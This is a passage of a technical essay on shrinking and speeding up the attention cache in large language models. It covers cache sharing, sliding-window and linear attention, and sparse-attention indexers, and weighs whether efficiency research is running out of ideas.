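| Sharing between layers | 48 | 49.3% |
| MQA | 12 | 49.4% |
| Sharing between layers | 12 | 48.8% |
| Sharing between layers | 6 | 49.1% |
| Sharing between layers | 2 | 46.8% |
| Sharing between layers | 1 | 41.1% |

At equal cache size, sharing keys and values between layers gave worse results than sharing them within layers. But MQA can't go below one set per layer, and halving its cache by sharing between layers made results only 0.4 points worse. The model didn't become noticeably faster, because each layer still has to load the shared set. Sharing between layers therefore shrinks the cache without reducing reads, while DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces reads without shrinking the cache.

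Sliding-window layers keep only the most recent tokens. Hybrid models combine them with full-attention layers, which keep every token, so they can still use distant text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares such hybrids with a model that uses full attention in every layer. With a window of 128 tokens, the hybrid did noticeably worse on general tests until the researchers added an "attention sink bias". Attention weights must normally add up to one, so a head has to put weight on the tokens in its window even when none of them are relevant. The sink absorbs that weight. With it, the hybrid matched or beat full attention on general tests and did better on complex reasoning.

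**Linear attention** replaces the cache with a fixed-size state. Without the softmax, the output for a query q can be rearranged:

Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The layer adds each new token to this matrix without reprocessing the old ones, but many tokens then share the same limited space. Newer versions let old content fade, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does this at different rates for different parts of the matrix.

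*Super Apriel* (Ostapenko, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter model in which every layer can switch between four kinds of attention. A KDA layer holds 524,288 numbers, as many as GQA-8 stores for 256 tokens. At about 16,000 tokens, a sliding-window layer used 0.48 times the computing resources of a full-attention layer, a KDA layer 0.21 times and a simpler linear layer 0.14 times. The recommended mixtures ranged from 2.9 times as fast as the original model, with 96% of its quality, to 10.7 times as fast, with 77%. These mixtures started from a model trained with full attention, so a hybrid trained from scratch might preserve more quality.

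Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines linear attention (KDA) with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which makes its context of a million tokens practical, according to LMSYS (2026). If three of every four layers used KDA and the fourth used MLA, the cache would average 144 numbers per token per layer, plus KDA's fixed-size states. That is less than twice V4-Pro's 80.7, though the method is largely different.

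| Saving | Multiplies with | Competes with |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Every design in the main series | Linear attention, whose state is sensitive to rounding |
| Discarding tokens | GQA, MLA | V4's merging |
| Sharing between layers | MQA, GQA (stored size only) | Sharing within a layer |
| Sliding-window layers | GQA, MLA in the remaining layers | Sparse attention, V4's merging |
| Linear-attention layers | GQA, MLA in the remaining layers | Sparse attention, V4's merging |

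Most of these entries follow from what each method removes, and few teams have tested the combinations. A Databricks study that did found that full-attention layers could share their caches with no visible loss on long texts, but too much sharing between sliding-window layers hurt quality. So even when the savings from two methods multiply in theory, quality can limit how far they can be combined.

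Even so, the leading open models are increasingly hybrid, according to SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid attention*. The main series includes the savings from hybrids only when DeepSeek uses them, so it probably understates recent progress.

### What the Native Sparse Attention team tried first

Few papers describe what their authors abandoned. Yuan and colleagues do, for three approaches.

One design that Yuan and colleagues dropped for practical reasons was clustering, which stores similar keys together so that a query can find the most promising group and read only that. Clustering takes extra computation, which the model has to repeat during training as the keys change. Some clusters also grow much larger than others, which leaves part of the hardware idle. Yuan and colleagues give no quality score for clustering.

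Yuan and colleagues also tried scoring blocks with a fixed rule, as Quest does. For each block, the rule records the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the keys. If a block has the keys (1, −2) and (3, 1), the smallest values are 1 and −2, and the largest are 3 and 1. For a query of (2, −1), the highest score these limits allow is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8, but the keys actually score 4 and 5. A block can therefore rank high without containing a high-scoring key, which may be why such rules miss many important tokens. A model trained with this rule had a higher training loss than one trained with NSA.

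The remaining approach, which trained a block selector with an auxiliary loss, also did worse than NSA. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many people or operations any of these trials took, so even well-documented failures are missing from the count of effort.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese company, had already built its failed design, a mix of linear and full attention, into a product called MiniMax-Text-01. For its M2 model, released in October 2025, it went back to full attention with eight sets of keys and values per layer, much like the GQA of 2023.

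Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, and so had smaller hybrids. Clear weaknesses appeared only at a larger scale, in multi-step reasoning tasks. The team then designed tests for these weaknesses and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again, but nobody knew whether the tests would predict the performance of an even larger model. On harder tasks, it also takes far more computation to tell a real difference from chance.

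Sun's other reasons concern software. Many linear designs are limited by memory speed even during training. Their state needs higher precision, and it was unclear how well they would work with prefix caching, which reuses the stored beginning of a conversation, or with speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them together. Sun thought all these problems were solvable.

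MiniMax also tried sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company continued training models with various mixtures of windowed and full attention for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table compares one of these models with a full-attention model.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
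| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation based on material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Software repair, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |

A team that ran only the first two tests would have found a large saving and no loss of quality. The loss appears in long texts, which are the reason for shrinking the cache. This is a reason to be cautious about every claim of equal quality in the main series, especially for V4's merging, which nobody has tested separately.

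These failures also took a lot of compute. M2 uses 9.8 billion parameters per token, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 5.9 × 10²² operations, six times as many as both NSA models together. Adding one such run to the count hardly changes r, because the experiments for later designs were even larger. r would change substantially only if many companies had run similar trials without reporting them.

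Xiaomi's success with sliding windows seems to contradict MiniMax's failure. MiniMax also tried attention sinks, and Sun says the sinks were not the problem. He suspects that the model had learned early in training which heads should search distant text, and that later training could hardly change this. If so, MiniMax's experiments show that windows are hard to add to a finished model, not that they don't work.

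Scholak (2025) writes in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that people online concluded within days that efficient attention was dead, although MiniMax had not claimed this. In June 2026, MiniMax published a new efficient design, described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An indexer scores every earlier token and gives each block of 128 tokens the highest score of any token in it. Each group of heads then reads the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens.

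The indexer learns through an auxiliary loss, much like the selector that Yuan and colleagues had abandoned. Lai and colleagues trained one 109-billion-parameter model this way, using sparse attention for the rest of its 3 trillion training tokens after a warm-up of 40 billion. Its training loss was nearly identical to that of full attention. Auxiliary losses can therefore work in a model that learns with sparse attention from early on. The training method resembles the one DeepSeek used for DSA, so we can't tell from this result which part of the method made the difference.

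They also converted a model already trained with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another long-text test, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 for full attention. Unlike a sliding window, the indexer can select any distant token, which may be why this conversion worked when the earlier ones had failed.

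A list of failures compiled in early 2026 would have included both auxiliary losses for selecting blocks and MiniMax's work on efficient attention, but both would have come off the list by summer. Recent failures are harder to classify than old ones because fewer people have had time to try again, so a count made now will tend to understate how productive recent research was.

### Savings in use before others published them

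The series also omits some savings that worked, such as those at Character.AI. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* names Noam Shazeer, who invented MQA, as one of the company's founders. dsdanielpark (2024) summarises the company's June 2024 account of how it served its models. Character.AI combined MQA with windows of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers. Sharing caches between neighbouring layers saved another factor of two to three. Together, these changes made the cache more than 20 times smaller. Best of AI adds that the company stored the cache at 8 bits.

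The same recipe can be applied to the reference layer with 64 heads, for a conversation of 8,192 tokens:

1. MQA stores 256 numbers per token.
2. Five of six layers keep only an eighth of the tokens, so the average falls to about 69.
3. Sharing between layers reduces it to between 23 and 35.

V4-Pro stores about 89 numbers per token at this length. Judged on cache size alone, a chatbot company was ahead of V4 almost two years before V4's release, and the main series has made no progress since. This calculation, if accepted, would be strong evidence that savings had run out by mid-2024.

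Quality is again the obstacle, because no published comparison tests Character.AI's exact recipe against full attention. The recipe therefore cannot count as a saving at equal quality. The company's models had to hold entertaining conversations, which makes less demanding use of long texts than repairing software does. According to Blockchain News, the company accepted that MQA can lower scores on some general benchmarks because efficiency mattered more for its purposes. MiniMax's results suggest that a model with so many windowed layers could perform much worse on long documents.

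*Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* combines sliding windows with cache sharing between layers, a design it describes as closely related to the one in Character.AI's post. It reports large memory savings without a loss of quality on short or long tasks. The paper appeared in September 2024, three months after the post, but the methods may have been in use for much longer, since Character.AI said that its serving costs had fallen 33-fold since late 2022, partly because of them. Dating each saving by the first paper with test results would therefore date some of them too late.

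It is hard to know how often this happens at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because these companies rarely describe the attention in their main models. Open releases occasionally reveal some details. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. These models use sliding windows, and Sun writes that their structure surprised MiniMax. A count based on papers can't be expected to include a design that a competitor's pretraining lead could not guess.

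Secrecy hides the effort behind designs as well as the savings they achieve. If closed laboratories had the best designs years ago, the public series partly measures how long others took to rediscover them. Rediscovery is usually easier than discovery, because researchers who see a rival offering cheap long contexts know that a solution exists. The public record would then make ideas look easier to find than they were.

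### Why sparse attention took so long to pay off

Sparse attention is much older than the 2025 designs. Ostapenko and colleagues cite 2019 work by Child and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues cite designs from 2020 that combined local windows with a few tokens visible to the whole text. Most early versions fixed the attention pattern in advance. The large gains of 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from new ideas, better software, or longer texts.

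Longer texts explain a great deal. By Lai and colleagues' formulas, the attention operations per token at a context of N tokens are

GQA: 2 × heads × head dimension × N

sparse: groups × indexer dimension × N + 4 × heads × head dimension × 2,048

The model has 64 attention heads of 128 numbers each, divided into four groups. An indexer dimension of 128 reproduces the published 28.4-fold reduction at a million tokens.

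| Context | GQA, millions of operations | Sparse, millions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 | 69 | None |
| 8,192 | 134 | 71 | 1.9 |
| 65,536 | 1,074 | 101 | 10.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 604 | 28.4 |

The design is the same in every row. In 2019, when Shazeer timed his models on 128 tokens, it would have saved nothing, so researchers had little reason to develop it. The six years without a practical version are therefore weak evidence that the problem was hard. The rise from 1.9 to 28.4 comes entirely from the length of the text, so it doesn't measure research progress. Comparing designs at a fixed length removes this effect from the savings, but researchers still choose problems based on the text lengths common at the time.

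Speed also depends on software. Lai and colleagues' code for picking the best blocks ran 5.1 times as fast as the standard PyTorch routine at 128,000 tokens. For processing prompts (prefill), their code reverses the usual order of work by loading a block of keys once and gathering all the queries that selected it, which raises the number of operations per byte moved from about 16 to about 85. Even so, the 28.4-fold reduction in arithmetic at a million tokens gave a 14.2-fold speedup in prefill and a 7.6-fold speedup in decoding. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) quotes speedups of 9.7 and 15.6 from MiniMax's earlier announcement, so the measured gain evidently depends on the setup.

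If better code was the main cause, researchers had found the idea by 2019 and spent the following years making it usable. That work should be included in the count of effort, but it is evidence about how much engineering an idea needs, and AI agents can already do some of that engineering. The work would not show that good ideas had become rarer.

There is also evidence for new ideas. NSA did better than Quest with the same token budget, and the biggest difference between them is that NSA's model learned to select during training. MiniMax's fixed windows failed on long texts, while its learned selection nearly matched full attention. New designs are still appearing. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the cache as a tree of summaries, so that a query can follow a few promising branches instead of scoring every token. At 524,000 tokens, its model decoded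 3.8 times as fast as one with full attention.

All three causes probably contributed, which makes the usual account of fishing out less suitable. In Kortum's model, the value of a draw never changes, so a poor draw stays useless. But an attention design can be worthless at 2,000 tokens and valuable at a million, or be impractical for years until someone writes the right code. Some of the recent gains may therefore come from old ideas that have become worth using. While such ideas remain, returns can stay high even if researchers are finding fewer new ones.

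## Whether the remaining savings are limited

Savings can slow down for three reasons. Researchers may be running out of good ideas, which is called fishing out. The cache may be close to the smallest size at which a model can still retrieve information from earlier text. Or the cache may now add so little to the model's running time that shrinking it further hardly makes the model faster. Only the first would show that research is getting harder. More researchers can't push the cache below a true minimum, and a saving that makes little difference today can matter again when people use longer texts.

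### When attention stops being the main cost

If attention takes up a share p of decoding time and becomes k times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. Take p = 75% at 64,000 tokens, the middle of the range that Yuan and colleagues cite, and k = 11.6, their figure for Native Sparse Attention (NSA). The model becomes 1 / (0.25 + 0.065) = 3.2 times as fast, and attention now takes up about a fifth of the remaining time. If another team then made attention ten times faster still, the model would speed up by a factor of only 1.23. Even if attention took no time at all, the factor would be 1.26.

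In cache reads, the two improvements are nearly equal, at 3.5 and 3.3 doublings, but in speed they are worth 1.7 and 0.3.

Attention's share of the time rises again as texts get longer. The table is based on the assumptions that full attention takes time in proportion to text length, that NSA takes time in proportion to how much it reads, and that the rest of the model takes as long as before.

| Tokens in the cache | Attention's share, full attention | Attention's share, NSA | Speedup from a further tenfold cut |
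|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 27% | 9% | 1.08 |
| 65,536 | 75% | 20% | 1.23 |
| 262,144 | 92% | 45% | 1.68 |
| 1,048,576 | 98% | 75% | 3.11 |

At a million tokens, NSA reads about as much as full attention does at 65,536, so attention again takes up three quarters of the time.

Measured times show the same trend. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model with full attention took 8.6 milliseconds per token at 131,000 tokens and 23.4 at 524,000. If attention was the only part whose time grew with length, the rest of the model took about 3.7 milliseconds, and attention's share of the total time rose from 57% to 84%. The share is higher still in large batches. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* that cache reads take up more than 94% of a decoding step for full-attention models with large batches and a million tokens.

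DeepSeek-V4 has already achieved much of the available saving. At a million tokens, V4-Pro reads 19 million numbers per layer, about a seventh of what grouped-query attention (GQA-8) reads at 65,536 tokens. On the table's assumptions, attention would take up about 30% of the time, and a further tenfold cut in these reads would speed up the model by a factor of 1.4. Attention's share would return to 75% only for texts longer than 7 million tokens.

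### How much memory exact recall needs

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and each text is three tokens long, so there are eight possible texts. A model with only two bits of memory can be in only four states after reading a text. It gives the same answer whenever it is in the same state, so it can repeat at most four of the eight texts correctly.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved the general version for models with a fixed-size memory in *Repeat After Me* (2024). Such a model needs at least L × log₂D − 1 bits of memory to repeat L random tokens from a vocabulary of D correctly at least half the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 15.6 bits, or about two bytes, per token. The proof assumes that every token is equally likely and that the copy must be perfect. It puts no limit on the model's parameters or computation.

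The same counting argument applies to a cache if the cache is the model's only record of the text. The table compares the designs with this bound. The top two rows assume 61 layers and 16 bits per number, and the other two use the models' own dimensions and precision.

| Design | Bytes per token | Multiple of the bound | Doublings above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,998,848 | 1,000,000 | 20.0 |
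| GQA-8 | 249,856 | 128,000 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 4,900 | 2,500 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 460 | 8.8 |

None of these designs is close to the bound of two bytes per token, but not all of the remaining nine or eleven doublings are achievable in practice. A model could reach the bound by storing only the text and recomputing the keys and values whenever it needs them. For V4-Pro at a million tokens, that would take about 10¹⁷ operations for every new token, a million times what the model needs to process one token. Nobody knows how far above the bound the practical minimum is. The bound itself would be lower for real text, which is more predictable than random tokens. A model with a perplexity of 8 could in principle compress text to three bits per token.

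Looking up a fact also takes less memory than copying the whole input. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that, for a simple lookup task with inputs of length N, a model with a fixed-size state must store at least N/(2p) numbers of p bits each. For a million tokens and 16-bit numbers, the minimum is 32,768 numbers, and one linear-attention layer in Super Apriel holds 16 times as many. *Just read twice* (2024) shows that the bound for a related task falls by a factor of k if the model reads the prompt k times, so rereading can partly replace memory.

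A model with enough memory is not guaranteed to recall what it has stored. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, the best fixed-memory model needed about 100 times as many examples as Transformers to learn copying. In a small experiment in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a linear-attention model needed a larger state for accurate lookup as the number of stored pairs grew, while full attention remained almost perfectly accurate.

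Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that any method that approximates attention to within a fixed percentage needs memory proportional to n × d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the size of each key. This limit holds when d is at least a certain multiple of log n. Their proof stores an arbitrary table of bits in the values and gives each row a key pointing in a nearly independent direction. A query aimed at one key then makes attention return that row. Any row might be requested, so the memory must hold the whole table. The limit still applies when each query needs only a few tokens but nobody knows in advance which ones, as in NSA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which keep every token.

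The proof allows arbitrary keys and values, but a trained model computes both from the same token vector, and multi-head latent attention already exploits this. The proof also doesn't give a minimum in bytes. With Haris and Onak's constants, it would need keys of about 18,500 numbers for a million tokens, while the designs here use 128 to 576. The result therefore describes how memory must grow in the worst case, but doesn't rule out a cache ten times smaller than V4's.

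*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) suggests that further savings could come from using information about future queries. Without any such information, even sophisticated compression generally has no better guarantee than keeping a random sample. Partial information is enough to improve on that guarantee, and training can supply it.

These limits concern storage. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) describes a model that stores every key and value in a hash table and finds an exact match in roughly constant time, however long the text is. Its memory grows with the text, but the amount it reads need not. Haris and Onak also show that any method that fixes its reading pattern in advance can be forced to do work proportional to the length of the whole text, so the model must choose what to read based on content.

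The cache can also be stored in cheaper memory. At a million tokens, Wang and colleagues keep the individual tokens in the host computer's memory. The accelerator holds summaries that take up less than 7% of the full cache's size, plus some buffers. Their model takes 8.35 milliseconds per token, compared with 177 for full attention, which also has to fetch part of its cache from the host.

### The cost of choosing what to read

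DSA limits how many tokens the main attention reads, but its indexer still scores every earlier token. Given DeepSeek-V3.2's dimensions, indexer keys make up 88% of the cache reads at 65,536 tokens and 99% at a million. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) measured prefill on a million tokens and found that scoring and selection took 53% of the time in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3. They took this much time even though V4-Flash scores merged entries instead of single tokens and GLM-5.3 reuses selections in several layers.

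In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the indexer in a quarter of the layers and let the remaining layers reuse the most recent selection, because neighbouring layers mostly select the same tokens. The choice of layers matters a great deal. In a 30-billion-parameter model, keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average score on five long-text tests from 50.2 to 43.0, while searching for the best layers to keep gave an average of 49.9. After they trained the model to share selections, keeping every fourth indexer worked almost as well as keeping all of them (50.6 against 51.0).

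*Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) lets each layer use the selection from the previous indexer, so that the layer's own indexer can run at the same time as its attention. This reduces waiting but not reads. In IndexCache's test model, neighbouring layers shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens, while the overlap reported in *Multi-layer Indexer* corresponds to about 59% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% in GLM-5. The method works despite this lower overlap, so many of the selected tokens probably matter little.

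AttentionIndex groups similar indexer keys into clusters. For each query, it scores one representative per cluster, then runs the normal indexer only on the keys in the highest-scoring clusters. The number of clusters still grows with the text, but on GLM-5.3 there is only about one for every 128 tokens. The tree of summaries from Wang and colleagues removes the linear scan, so the work of selection grows with the logarithm of the length of the text.

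The published speedups are hard to compare because their baselines differ.

| Work | Speedup | Compared with | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndexCache, a quarter of the indexers | 1.82 in prefill, 1.48 in decoding at 200,000 tokens | The same 30-billion-parameter model with all indexers | Long-text average 49.9, down from 50.2 |
| Multi-layer Indexer, half of the indexers | Up to 1.145 in decoding | IndexCache with half of the indexers, on DeepSeek-V3.2 | RULER 4.0% below the original model, against 2.7% for IndexCache |
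| AttentionIndex, fastest setting | 1.8 in prefill at a million tokens | GLM-5.3 scoring every indexer key | RULER 73.6, down from 81.8 |
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 3.2 in prefill, 3.8 in decoding at 524,000 tokens | Full attention in a 4-billion-parameter model | RULER 69.7, against 58.0 for the best full-attention version |

The largest speedups come from the only comparison with full attention. A better measure of what the tree adds is its speed relative to a version that has only one level of summaries and scores all of them. The tree was 1.1 times as fast as that version at 131,000 tokens and 1.9 times as fast at two million.

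AttentionIndex also reports an accuracy gain of up to 18.4 points over HiSA, a rival shortcut, but the same setting loses 8.2 points compared with scoring every key. A slower setting loses 4.3 points on GLM-5.3 and 1.7 on V4-Flash. Park and Hwu leave making each decoding step more efficient to future work.

### New gains or repairs?

All the work on indexers except the tree reduces overhead that DSA introduced. Counting these savings on top of DSA's 64-fold cut in the main attention's reads would count some of the reduction twice. The series for reads avoids this double counting because it includes the indexer from the start.

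By that measure, IndexCache is a substantial gain. With a quarter of its indexers, DeepSeek-V3.2 would read 3.3 million numbers per layer at 65,536 tokens instead of 9.6 million, an improvement of 1.5 doublings. Dilbaz and colleagues tested this setting on V3.2 and found scores within 1.6% of the original on three sets of long-text tests. IndexCache has eight authors, and its simplest version doesn't require retraining the model. The step from latent attention to V3.2 achieved 2.0 doublings and involved 30 authors by the low count, so IndexCache saved almost three times as much per author. However, IndexCache started from a finished design, and earlier researchers had already reused selections between layers in models with full attention.

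The same change increases decoding speed by only 0.3 doublings. Dilbaz and colleagues removed all but two of V3.2's indexers and found that a single request decoded just 31% faster at 128,000 tokens, which implies that the indexers had taken about a quarter of the time. On GLM-5, the gain was 24% at 195,000 tokens. IndexCache with a quarter of the indexers already makes V3.2 23% faster at 128,000 tokens, and adding the Multi-layer Indexer raises this to 32%. At these lengths, even an excellent new indexer could do little to speed up a single request further.

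### The case for depletion

The recent papers look like refinements of a nearly finished design. They remove inefficiencies from sparse attention, and their speedups over models that already use it are less than twofold. Saving more usually lowers quality. When Bai and colleagues kept only an eighth of the indexers, their average long-text score fell from 50.2 to 46.1, even with the best choice of layers.

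More original approaches have not yet achieved much. Ho and colleagues prompt a model to specify which part of the text to attend to, so that no indexer has to search for it. One model attended to 46% fewer tokens, with accuracy 1.4 points lower, and another attended to 20% fewer, with accuracy 2.1 points lower. Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, send each token to only some of the heads, and each head stores only the tokens it receives. With 8 of 32 heads active, the layer stores a quarter and reads about a sixteenth of what 32 ordinary heads would, but the largest model they trained has 1.2 billion parameters.

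This evidence is weaker than it looks. The indexer takes only a quarter of the time, so small speedups don't show that ideas are scarce. Researchers have also had little time to find savings, since DeepSeek released its indexer in September 2025 and IndexCache followed in March 2026. Training can also remove quality losses caused by changing a finished model, as it did when Bai and colleagues trained their model to share every fourth indexer.

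### The case for continued supply

The case for more savings is that memory use is still far from its bound, reads have no similar bound, and eight people easily found another 1.5 doublings. Texts are also getting longer, which makes further savings more valuable and gives developers a reason to look for them.

But the memory bound leaves out computation, so a large gap shows only that the memory limit is far away. Longer texts make savings more valuable, but they don't make new ways to save easier to find. Further savings may also be harder to achieve than those from IndexCache, which removes repeated work between layers, because little repetition remains once three quarters of the indexers are gone.

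Of the three explanations, the idea that memory use is already near its minimum has the least support. Another, that resource use no longer matters, explains the small gains for single requests at around 100,000 tokens, but not those at a million, where selection still takes more than half of prefill. If researchers keep working on requests of that length and cache reads at equal quality stop falling, a shortage of ideas would become the more likely explanation. IndexCache is evidence against a shortage so far, but it is one success, and nobody has counted the failed attempts.
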